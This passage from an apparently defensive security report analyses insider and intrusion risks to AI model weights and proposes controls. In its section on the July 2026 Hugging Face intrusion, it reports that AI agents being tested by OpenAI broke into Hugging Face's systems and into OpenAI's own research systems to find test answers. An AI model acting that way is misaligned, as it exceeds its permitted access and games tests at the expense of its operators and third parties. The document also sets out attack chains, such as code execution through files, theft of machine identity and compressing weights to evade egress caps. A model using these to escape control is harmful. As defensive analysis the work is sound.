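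xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI is a separate matter. Judge Lin first dismissed it in February 2026. In her ruling, which Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes, she wrote that Li and a second engineer had transferred source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to. At that stage a court generally assumes that the facts a plaintiff alleges are true, so her words don't amount to a finding against either man. She dismissed an amended version on 15 June, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. The dismissal concerns what OpenAI did and leaves open what Li took.

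### Conversations: the charges against an OpenAI engineer

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI had found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September, and investigators believe someone put it there around 28 September. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that staff used the room to discuss research, unreleased products and dealings with government agencies. Surveillance footage allegedly shows Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it.

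If the allegations are true, the OpenAI engineer sought spoken know-how and business plans, which may not have existed in any file he could open. These were harder to reach than code and documents. An engineer's account would normally open those without any further step, but he had not met at least one condition for access to the room. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). An access graph that includes only computers would omit the room and the people in it.

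His alleged preparation fits the argument better than the recorder does. According to the complaint, he spent about a month asking an AI productivity agent about meeting rooms and their calendars. A court filing also describes him using an AI tool for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. None of this suggests that the tool gave him anything he lacked permission to see. But a search across many documents can reveal where an executive will be next week even if no single document does, so the tool belongs on the graph as a separate component.

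In mid-October Alfozan was in federal custody, and a detention hearing was due on 19 October. Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations, and the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved.

### Outsiders who got in

Intruders have reached similar places. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, and the company said he had reached only chat channels open to all staff. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. Another security company, Cathedral Systems, claimed in October to have reached chat channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models, but Anthropic said the exposed data consisted of some business contacts and basic user account records.

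These three incidents, which Reuters recounts in the same investigation, are useful to compare because the intruders did not start with jobs at the company. They still reached messages and code, but nobody reported reaching weights. The comparison is imperfect because Hacktron and Cathedral may have stopped once they had made their point, whereas a spy would have carried on.

### The thefts that nobody caught

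All of these cases became public because someone noticed. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Ding began copying files in May 2022 and that Google learned of some uploads in December 2023, about 19 months later. xAI found the copying it attributes to Li after 17 days, in a routine review of security logs. If Ding had stopped after his first few uploads and stayed in his job, the copying might never have been discovered.

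Thefts that were never detected or disclosed could change the order in either direction. A researcher who memorises a training recipe and uses it at her next company leaves no upload to find, so the record probably understates the theft of know-how. Copying weights should be easier to notice because they are large, but the people most able to steal them, such as administrators and state-backed teams, may also be the best at avoiding notice, and a company that discovers such a theft may prefer not to announce it.

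Three caught cases, none involving weights, are quite compatible with weight theft being common but mostly undetected. Suppose insiders stole weights as often as everything else combined. If companies caught both kinds of theft equally often, three caught cases would include no weight thefts one time in eight. If companies caught weight thefts only a tenth as often as other thefts, about one caught case in eleven would involve weights, and three cases would include none about three times in four. The three cases are also not a random sample of the thefts that companies caught, because prosecutors and employers choose which ones to take to court.

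Nobody has counted the failed attempts either, or the staff who had the same access and took nothing. Without those numbers, the cases cannot provide values of *p* for a real access graph. They do show that insiders can take valuable material without privilege escalation, and a company could confirm this from its own permission records.

The two leaks of weights that RAND counts, from Meta and Mistral, were discovered in another way, when the models appeared in public. A thief who secretly ran a stolen model on his own machines would give no such sign.

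## How limited access grows into wider access

Linwei Ding seems to have copied only documents that his account at Google could already open. An insider who wants something outside his permissions has to widen his access first. He can do this by privilege escalation, by lateral movement, or by alternating between the two.

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody granted, as when a notebook user becomes an administrator of the machine her notebook runs on. Lateral movement means using access to one system to get into another, as when someone finds a password on one server and uses it to log in to a second. The second server need not be more important than the first. Misuse of granted access means using a permission the company gave for a purpose it would not approve. It involves neither escalation nor lateral movement, and every check works as designed.

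Privilege escalation and lateral movement usually depend on a fixable flaw. Insiders can misuse access they already have without exploiting any flaw, so a company that looks only for flaws will miss this misuse.

On an access graph, misuse follows edges whose probability is already 1, lateral movement crosses an edge to another component, and escalation raises the probability of uncertain edges to 1. The imaginary researcher in the earlier example has a one in ten chance of gaining control of a GPU machine. If she succeeds, she can do whatever that machine's identity is allowed to do, with no further condition to meet. She may also find credentials there for another system, where she can try to escalate again.

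Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a researcher runs a job that reads a storage area closed to her own account. Her account has gained no permissions, and the job has used only those an administrator gave it, so the permission records look normal. But she has read files that the company meant to keep from her. It is safest to count this as escalation, because the company never decided to give her that access.

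### Four trust relations that let access grow

An attacker's access grows when a component accepts a request without enough proof that it is authorized. Four such trust relations recur in AI clusters, and a defender can find all of them before an attack by checking permission records and system settings.

**A job runs with more permission than its author**, as in the researcher's case above. To find such jobs, a defender can list who can change the code that runs under each service account and what the account can open, then check whether any of those people would be refused access to any of those things themselves. Some differences nearly always exist, and many are deliberate. For example, the job that uploads checkpoints has to read them, even though few of the engineers who maintain it need to. The worrying differences are the ones nobody chose. Build systems are a good place to start,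 since they run code from many people and hold credentials that few of those people have.

**Many jobs share one credential.** The credential must then permit everything that any of the jobs needs, so each job can do what all the others can. Suppose 20 jobs each need a different storage area, and each job has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. With separate credentials, each area has a 1 per cent chance of exposure. With a shared credential, that chance rises to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), because an attacker who compromises any one job can reach all 20 areas.

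That calculation assumes that jobs are compromised independently. Separate credentials help much less if all the jobs contain the same flawed library. An insider who runs one of the 20 jobs as part of her work can already use the shared credential to reach the other 19 areas. Defenders should therefore count how many jobs use each credential and compare the access it grants with the access each job needs.

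**Some files that are handled as data can run code when a program loads them.** Some model formats allow this, as described earlier, and so can datasets when the software that loads them follows instructions in the files. Anyone who can write such a file can then run code wherever a job opens it. A data engineer who can only edit datasets may therefore be able to run programs on machines she can't log in to. Wherever a program loads files from a less trusted zone, defenders should check what the loader will execute.

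**A machine's own identity has permissions that the jobs on it lack.** A machine in a Kubernetes cluster has to fetch containers, report its condition and obtain the secrets its jobs need, so it has an identity separate from theirs. A job that can use that identity gains permissions its author never had. A job that gains full control of the machine may also be able to read the credentials of every other job there. Defenders should check whether containers can obtain the machine's identity, what that identity permits, and which projects share machines.

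These faults are worse in combination. A harmless-looking file can start code on a machine, the code can use the machine's identity to get a shared credential, and that credential can open a system the file's author has never used.

### Research on tenant isolation, 2024

In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz found all of these relations except the shared credential on Hugging Face, where customers run models and small applications on shared machines. These customers are called tenants, and tenant isolation is what stops one tenant from reaching another's models or data.

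The researchers first examined a Hugging Face service that lets people try hosted models. They uploaded a model containing code, and the service ran it. Hugging Face scanned uploaded files and marked the dangerous ones, but still loaded them. The warning could help people decide whether to download a model, but it didn't protect Hugging Face's own servers.

The code ran in a container that should have confined it, but the container could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies a machine with its identity. The researchers could therefore act as the machine and obtain secrets that would have let them move through the cluster. Wiz described this setup as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

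A second service hosted customers' applications. Each application ran in a restricted environment, but the job that built it from the customer's instructions had wider access. The build job could reach an internal container registry, which stored packaged programs for many customers. It could overwrite any of those packages, so one customer could have changed the programs that others ran.

Wiz recommended three fixes:

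- limiting the metadata service so that containers cannot obtain the machine's identity
- requiring authentication at the container registry, even though it was internal, and restricting who could use it
- running untrusted models in a sandbox

Hugging Face said it had completely mitigated the risks, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Bugs Put Hugging Face AI Platform in a 'Pickle'*. It continued to accept the unsafe Pickle format because many developers use it, though it called this "a burden on our engineering and security teams".

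Hugging Face's response makes the individual faults credible, but the claims about their consequences are less certain. Wiz wrote that it could compromise the entire service. Its published evidence shows only that it obtained secrets and could have overwritten packages, though it had good reason not to go further. Wiz also sells software that finds such faults, and Hugging Face was already using some of it when the research appeared. The researchers believed that other hosted AI platforms had similar problems, but their detailed evidence comes only from Hugging Face.

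For an insider, projects on a company's internal cluster are comparable to customers on a hosted platform. The platform is designed on the assumption that some customers are hostile, whereas the internal cluster mostly serves colleagues. If isolation failed between customers on the platform, a developer has little reason to assume that it works between two research teams. The comparison has limits, because a developer can vet its staff and refuse files of unknown origin, which a public platform can't easily do.

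### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Two years later, an intrusion at Hugging Face followed a similar course through a different service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing carried out the intrusion, and that agents at OpenAI also gained unauthorised access to the company's own research systems.

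When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between Thursday 9 July and Monday 13 July. The disclosure describes four stages of the attack and lists the repairs, but does not match the two. The table below pairs each repair with the stage it affects most and gives the failed boundary, inferred from what the agents reached next.

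| What the agents reached | What this gave them | Boundary that failed | Main published repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data-processing worker | Secrets and tokens available to the worker, and its source code | Between an uploaded file and the program that reads it | Hugging Face closed the paths that let a dataset run code |
| The machine under the worker | Control beyond the worker's own container | Between a container and its host | It rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the checks on what its clusters will run |
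| Cloud and cluster credentials | The ability to act as trusted parts of the infrastructure | Between one machine and the wider systems that trust it | It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution |
| Several internal clusters | Access to further internal systems | Between one cluster and the next | It removed the intruder from all affected clusters and improved its alerts |

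The worker opened files that strangers had uploaded, so it was one of the most likely places for hostile code to run and should have held almost no secrets. But its environment contained secrets and tokens that the agents could use elsewhere, even before they controlled the machine.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not explain how the agents got from the worker to the machine. According to Axios, OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 production servers and gained full administrative control of at least one. The number they fully controlled could be much higher, but if it was close to one, most of the spread did not require full control.

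The credentials probably mattered more than the machine. Rebuilding a machine shuts out whoever controlled it, but a stolen credential may work from somewhere else until the company revokes it. Hugging Face therefore had to rebuild the machine and revoke the credentials, and it also advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

The timeline lists cloud metadata among the places the agents went once they had a foothold. This resembles the 2024 fault, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face had failed to apply the fix, which stops an ordinary container from obtaining a machine's identity. Someone who already controls the machine can use that identity, so the remaining protection is to give it very few permissions.

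The last boundary failed because credentials taken in one part of the infrastructure gave access to others. Replacing them made the stolen ones useless, but anyone who stole new credentials with the same permissions could reach the same clusters. The disclosure mentions additional guardrails without describing them, so Hugging Face may also have narrowed what the credentials permit.

Much of the lateral movement happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that the response had been too slow, though the company did not publish how long the delay was.

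The agents took far less than they could apparently reach. Hugging Face first reported that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether customers were affected. In the later timeline, as Schneier quotes it, the customer content consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests the agents were trying to pass. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. According to Axios, they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

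Most of these facts come from the company that suffered the intrusion and the company whose agents caused it. Both have reputations to protect, but neither had an obvious reason to make up the route the intrusion took. Claims about what the agents left untouched are harder to confirm because they depend on complete logs.

### The ByteDance intern, 2024

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for allegedly having "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Fortune (2024) reported. The dispute was about interference with colleagues' work inside a shared research environment.

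By then, Chen reports in the South China Morning Post, much larger claims were circulating on Chinese social media. One rumour was that the intern had disrupted 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of more than $10 million. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated.

ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million at the time. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It said the tampering affected one research project in its commercialisation technology team, but no official projects or other business.

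The court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the claim, and to forfeit his internship pay. It treated the matter as a breach of contract, according to 杨's report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the appeal was still under way in mid-October 2026.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his own account in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He said another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and managers had not intervened, so he had an AI model write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. He said he interfered with the jobs about five times over roughly ten days, and he denied poisoning any model.

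Former colleagues responded with a long technical report. They allege that the disruption lasted from March until 30 July 2024 and affected several projects, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026). ifeng identifies two of these, a research project using about a hundred GPUs and a strategically important video-generation project, and reports that the disruption also affected some infrastructure support staff.

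| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An intern interfered with other people's training jobs | ByteDance | The intern admits stopping jobs |
| The damage involved 8,000 GPUs and over $10 million | Social media posts | ByteDance denies it |
| The tampering happened in June and July and affected one research project | ByteDance | The company's allegation; former colleagues describe wider disruption |
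| There were about five stoppages in ten days | The intern | Former colleagues dispute it |
| Disruption lasted more than four months and affected several projects | Former colleagues | The intern had not publicly responded to the new report |
| The intern must pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship pay | Court of first instance | Under appeal |

ifeng checked the public profiles of three named witnesses and found that all had been ByteDance interns. Two were joint first authors of the video-generation project. This makes it likely that the report comes from people who were there, but it can't confirm what they allege. They had reason to be angry about lost work, just as ByteDance had reason to keep the reported damage small and Tian to minimise his part in it. Huxiu itself warns that the report gives one side's account.

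It is easier to identify which boundary failed than how much damage was done. If Tian is right, two interns could stop other people's jobs, which suggests that members of their group had considerable power over one another's work. According to the colleagues' account, one of the projects also kept prepared training inputs on a server that the whole group used, which made it a shared trust zone. Someone who already belonged to the group could exploit either arrangement without privilege escalation, simply by misusing what the group shared.

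An insider with this kind of shared access can do serious harm without obtaining a copy of the weights. A stopped job wastes computing time until someone restarts it. Altered code or training inputs may be worse, because the job can run for days and produce a bad model, which the team may blame on its own ideas.

### A deletion in Beijing

A criminal case from the same year is firmer evidence that shared access can outlast its purpose. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Beijing technology company told the staff of its AI drama department to move their files from one server cluster to another. It sent three notices between 23 July and 5 August 2024, saying the department would lose the right to use the old cluster. An engineer named Wang acknowledged the instruction.

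Wang's previous account and password still worked when he logged in to the old cluster on 3 September. He found none of his department's files. He then used top-level administrator permission to delete files belonging to the AI games department and went home. Maintenance staff noticed a fault and stopped the deletion 17 hours later, after it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had developed.

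Wang said he had thought the files were no longer useful. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he wanted to free up space for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the judgment.

Two access controls failed. The old cluster still accepted Wang's login after the company had announced the end of the department's access, and someone from one department could use administrator permission on another department's files. The report doesn't explain how Wang got that permission. If he already had it, he did not need to escalate his privileges.

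### From an outside intrusion to an insider

The Hugging Face agents had to get from outside the company to a processing worker. Many insiders can skip that step. A researcher or data engineer who is allowed to run code on such a worker starts there.

For an intruder, the chance of reaching the other clusters is:

P(intruder succeeds) = P(entry) × P(later stages succeed, given entry)

An insider who can already run code on the same worker does not need to break in, so P(entry) is 1. If an outsider had a one in ten chance of entering, the insider would be ten times as likely to reach the other clusters, assuming the same skill, time and later conditions. How the agents entered therefore hardly affects this insider's chances.

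The later stages also apply to an insider because the machines check identities, which are the same in both cases. Once code runs on the worker, it has the worker's permissions, whether an employee or another company's AI agent wrote it. An employee who gained control of the machine could obtain the same credentials, and the other clusters would be no more likely to reject them.

Although the entry stage can otherwise be left out, it matters as much as the later stages for some insiders. A contractor who labels images, for example, may be able to upload or edit datasets but not run jobs on the machines that process them. If those machines execute instructions in a dataset, the contractor can cross the same boundary between data and code that the agents crossed.

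Even the later stages are only a rough guide to what a human employee could do. The agents' recorded actions averaged one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. A program working at that speed can keep trying after many failures, and few employees could search so widely without help. AI agents that a company runs internally could come much closer to that pace. But an employee may already know which clusters share credentials and where colleagues keep them, which the agents had to discover, and he can wait months for a suitable moment.

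The comparison is also limited because the agents were looking for answers to a test, and an insider looking for weights might have stopped earlier or gone somewhere else. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models and data, so the intrusion there does not show that the same route would lead to unreleased weights at a company that develops them. One successful intrusion also cannot establish how often such a route works, because failed attempts elsewhere may never become public.

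The intrusion is still good evidence that the four boundaries can fail one after another in a working AI platform. The ByteDance and Beijing cases are better evidence of what people do with staff access. In both, the harm seems to have come from permissions that colleagues or departments shared.

Hugging Face's first repair closed the path that let datasets run code on its processing workers. It would do little against an engineer who is authorized to run code there. The engineer's further access would depend on the secrets the worker held, the strength of its container, and what the machine's credentials gave access to in other clusters.

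## Controls that limit lateral movement

Once an engineer can run code on a data-processing worker, how much further she gets depends on the edges leading from it on the access graph. A company can remove some of those edges and make others less likely to work. Each control reduces risk roughly in proportion to how much its edge contributed to the paths that reach something valuable. None of these controls affects what her account can already open.

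### Network segmentation with default denial

Under default denial, the filter between two network segments blocks every connection that an administrator has not listed as permitted. The 17 components in the earlier inventory could connect in 272 ways, counting each direction separately. The main steps in a model's path from laptop to customer use about ten of these connections. Even if everyday work needs 50, listing them is much easier than finding every dangerous connection among the 272.

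Network segmentation removes attack paths that exist only because one machine can contact another. If a research job can't connect to the model registry, an attacker who controls the job can't use it to exploit a flaw in the registry's software. An AI security guide from RAND recommends segmenting the systems that process model weights, restricting network access for storing and moving the weights, and isolating the storage itself.

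*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, quotes NIST's definition of information flow control, which covers where information may travel but not who may read it. A stolen credential therefore still works from any machine on the permitted list. Shared services can also provide a way around the controls, as OpenAI found when jobs with no internet access reached the internet through its package mirror. The NIST text extends flow control to supporting traffic such as DNS (network name lookups), which an administrator thinking only about applications might leave unfiltered.

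The main drawback of default denial is upkeep. Research changes every week, and a missing allowlist entry stops somebody's experiment, so administrators come under pressure to write broad rules. A rule that lets all research machines contact all storage still counts as default denial, but it removes few of the paths an attacker could use to move between systems.

### One identity per job, and credentials that expire

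If every job has its own workload identity, a credential left among one project's files opens only what that job needed, whereas a shared credential would open everyone else's storage too. Someone has to write a role for each job and keep it current, and a company with hundreds of jobs will probably generate the roles from a template. A careless template gives every job the same broad permissions, so an auditor should check how far the permissions overlap as well as counting the identities.

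Controls on lateral movement still leave a job with its own permissions, which anyone who can edit its code can use. AI agents need particular care because an agent that uses its user's token has no identity of its own to restrict. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed, auditable permissions for AI agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a credential after finding it. xAI's exposed API key still worked 59 days after the first alert. A token with a one-hour life would have expired within an hour of being issued, even if nobody had read the alert. Expiry does not stop an attacker who still controls the job that uses the token, because the job receives a new token whenever the old one expires.

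Short-lived tokens make every job depend on the service that issues them. If that service fails for longer than a token lasts, training runs lose access to their storage. Some outside suppliers accept only a fixed API key, which the company must replace on a schedule. RAND's guide recommends restricting access to weights by role and privilege, but its list of controls for weights includes neither job identities nor credential expiry, even though jobs read the weights far more often than people do.

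### The invented example again

The researcher in the earlier example had two routes to checkpoint storage, one through a shared credential left in project storage and the other through a GPU machine and the control plane.

Suppose the company now gives each job its own identity. Most jobs no longer have a shared credential that someone could leave behind, so the chance of finding one falls from 0.4 to 0.05. The rest of the graph does not change.

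| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credential route | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Machine route | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024 | 0.024 |
| At least one route works | 1 − (0.80 × 0.976), about 22% | 1 − (0.975 × 0.976), about 5% |

The change to credentials has removed more than three-quarters of the risk. The same eightfold reduction in risk from the machine route would have lowered the total only from 22 to about 20 per cent, so the company was right to begin with credentials.

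The two routes now carry almost equal risk, and closing either one completely would leave a total risk of about 2.5 per cent. The next investment should go to the machine route, where improvements are likely to be cheaper because nobody has worked on it yet. The remaining work on the credential route is more awkward. For example, someone has to find the old tools that still need a shared credential and rewrite them one at a time. If the company removed administrative permissions from the identities of ordinary GPU machines, the 0.3 might fall to 0.03 and the total risk to about 2.7 per cent. The same change would protect everything else that the control plane can reach, which the example leaves out.

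A company-wide figure of 0.05 could mean that every team has a small chance of leaving a shared credential behind, or that one team in eight has changed nothing and still has the original 0.4. In the second case, a researcher on an unchanged team would still have a 20 per cent chance by the credential route alone, so the company should deal with shared credentials on those teams first.

### Rules for what may run

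Admission rules determine which programs a cluster will start. A basic rule, like the one OpenAI's admission controller applied in 2024, limits the privileges a container can have. In the example, such a rule would lower the 0.1 probability that a job gains control of its machine.

NIST control CM-7(5) calls for machines to run only software on an approved list. The company can enforce the list by signing each approved program and configuring the machines to reject any program without a valid signature.

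Thiergart and colleagues apply this strictly only where the weights are. Their draft puts every system that reads the most sensitive weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that runs only tested and signed code and prohibits interactive coding. Experiments that models write and run themselves take place outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges.

That division largely answers the objection that reviewing every notebook command would stop research. But some research needs direct access to the weights, including fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers in both fields would lose at least the notebooks that can open a protected model.

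Signing leaves two gaps. An insider who can approve code can approve something harmful, which is a reason to require a second person's approval. An attacker can also combine individually authorised operations to carry data out, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. They suggest having the chip's firmware accept operations only in an approved sequence, or merging operations into larger units and verifying that these cannot leak data alone or in combination. They leave open whether such methods are feasible for ordinary training and inference.

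Incoming data also needs admission rules because some files can run code, as datasets did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the draft standard, all outside data stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review anything flagged. Its developers acknowledge that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The isolation still helps because the staging area contains no weights and, if set up properly, no useful credentials that a harmful file running there could steal.

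### Separate administration of training and serving

In many companies, the same administrators can change both the training and serving clusters. Anyone who takes over one of their accounts can reach a model at every stage, from training to serving. Separate administration gives each cluster its own accounts and permissions, and preferably its own control plane, so that a training administrator cannot start a job on the inference servers or read the model registry.

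This control protects the released model from a person who controls training, and training from a person who got in through the serving cluster. It would not change either route in the example, since checkpoint storage is on the training side and someone on that side has to administer it. A company that keeps nearly finished checkpoints under weak protection gains little from the control, because a thief on the training side already has most of what he wants.

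To separate training from serving, the company must pay for a second set of administrators and tools, and it can no longer move GPUs freely between the two as demand changes. Poolside launches every job through one control plane, and its reinforcement learning constantly sends new weights from training GPUs to inference GPUs. Both groups of GPUs would have to stay on the training side, leaving only the customer-facing servers on the serving side.

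After any such split, the job that publishes finished models still needs permissions on both sides. Both sides may also accept logins from the same identity provider, whose administrators could then give themselves access to either.

### Fewer copies of the weights

Each extra copy of a model adds another target to the graph, with its own edges. Suppose an insider has a 3 per cent chance of reaching any one of the places that hold a complete model. If there are six such places and the chances are independent, the insider has about a 17 per cent chance of reaching at least one. Deleting four of the copies would reduce that to about 6 per cent without any new security software.

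Counting storage areas and the identities that can read them is more useful than counting files, because ninety checkpoints in one area, all open to the same people, are about as exposed as one. RAND's guide recommends a central inventory of production models, but an inventory limited to those would omit checkpoints and temporary copies.

Deleting copies can hamper developers, who use old checkpoints to study how a model learned and to restart a run when they discover a fault late. The same guide also calls for regular backups of the weights, which add more copies. A company can keep a backup out of easy reach by encrypting it under a key that no routine job can use. That still leaves the copies that training and inference servers are currently using, which must be readable for the servers to work.

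### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted so that a machine's administrator cannot read it. The processor sets aside memory that the host's operating system cannot read, and uses a key built into the chip to sign a fingerprint of the software that starts there. In a process called attestation, a key server compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. Under Anthropic's proposal, the key server releases the decryption key only to a machine running reviewed code.

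With confidential computing, access to a machine no longer gives access to the weights in its memory. It can also protect stored checkpoints, because anyone who copies the file gets only the encrypted version. In the example, both routes end at the same storage, so a control there works against both. If only one in ten attempts at that stage produced a readable copy, the researcher's overall chance of success would fall from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

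Current hardware does not fully protect model weights from insiders. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the machine's CPU, and the GPU doesn't control them itself. A flaw in the CPU's protection could therefore expose the weights on the GPU. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise to stop a data-centre technician who can open the machine, even though technicians are among the insiders these protections seem most useful against.

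The weights also travel between chips. The draft standard calls for accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to prove their identity to one another and encrypt everything they exchange, without relying on the host. This would cover direct GPU-to-GPU transfers, which do not appear in storage logs. The draft also calls for protection against tampering wherever weights are unencrypted, including in the computing cores.

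*Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the CPU. But new features take years to reach commercial chips, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their standard.

Even with better chips, someone would still have to decide which programs are safe, because attestation only shows which program a machine is running. This is manageable for inference servers, which run a fixed release for some time. It is harder for training code, which may change several times a day. A company that automatically approved each version would be giving the decryption key to whatever code its researchers had just written.

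### How fast the weights can leave

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a zone or the whole cluster over the network. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

A limit on transfer speed gives the company time to notice a theft, so the right setting depends on how long the company usually takes to notice one. xAI found the copying it attributes to Xuechen Li after 17 days. To make a 1-terabyte transfer last longer than that, the limit would have to be below about 5.5 megabits per second. Google took 19 months to learn of Linwei Ding's uploads. Stretching a 1-terabyte transfer over that period would require a limit of about 160 kilobits per second, which is far too slow for most research work.

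The bandwidth limit has to apply at the boundary of the zone that holds the weights, because training needs all the bandwidth it can get inside that zone. The limit also slows ordinary work that crosses the boundary. At 10 megabits per second, the 1.5-terabyte master copy of the largest *K2-Horizon* model would take two weeks to upload to outside storage, and its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The company must either keep checkpoint storage inside the zone or exempt the upload job from the limit, and the exempt job then becomes the best way for a thief to get the weights out.

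Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on each weight enclave, so that it holds even if every other measure fails. An administrator could change a limit set in software. They also suggest ways to reduce the bandwidth needed, such as removing a model's reasoning text from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combining results inside it. The cap relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they say that other controls are necessary if this is false.

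The draft allows encrypted physical media to be used for transfers above the network cap. The cap doesn't limit what those disks can carry, so the company has to guard the disks and their keys as carefully as the network.

### What compression does to the limit

An inexact copy of a model's weights can still be useful to a thief. Ordinary compression keeps a model quick to run, but a thief can accept a copy that needs repair before it works. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small a copy could be and still be useful. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a much smaller table of typical values, then trained the damaged model further to restore it.

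A model with 1.5 billion parameters was compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. After being restored and trained further, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. A model with random weights scored 25.6 per cent after the same further training, about what guessing would achieve, so the compressed weights had preserved the model's knowledge.

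The model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, roughly halfway to the score expected from guessing. However, the researchers used only 50 million tokens to restore this model, against a billion for the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. They suggest a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, because the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They did not fully evaluate that model, so the abstract's claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" is well supported only at its lower end, and only for a small model.

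The table shows what each level of compression would mean for a model with one trillion parameters, if the compression worked at that size. The last column gives the limit that would make a complete transfer take 90 days.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Limit for 90 days | Evidence that the copy is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 19 days | 2.1 Mbit/s | Common format for an original |
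| 8 | 1 TB | 9 days | 1 Mbit/s | The example above |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 32 hours | 148 kbit/s | Small loss on a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3 hours | 13 kbit/s | Suggested by numerical closeness only |

If a company set its limit from the size of the stored file, a delay it expected to last nine days might last only 32 hours. It is safer to calculate the limit from the smallest copy that a thief could plausibly restore. On present evidence, that means allowing for at least a sevenfold reduction from a one-byte copy, with some margin in case larger models compress better.

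Lowering the limit on outbound bandwidth slows theft, but it also reduces the number of users a service can support. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service receives about ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 10 megabits per second is enough for 3.6 million users, but 148 kilobits per second is enough for only about 53,000. A service with 100 million users needs about 280 megabits per second for text alone, and an attacker could send out a terabyte over a connection of that size in eight hours. A provider that large therefore cannot rely only on a cap on total bandwidth and also has to check that the outgoing data is really text for customers.

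The study's model of theft assumes that data can leave the inference server only through answers to customers, and that the attacker can use a small part of some of those answers. It uses the compressed size of the data and the amount that can leave each day to calculate how long the theft takes. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any day, the chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

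Under the study's most generous assumptions for the attacker, and with a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, stealing an uncompressed model of 1.8 trillion parameters through a text-only service would take about 6,000 days and almost certainly fail. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days and succeed about 83 per cent of the time. If the service also sends images, the theft would take 118 days without compression and under four days with it.

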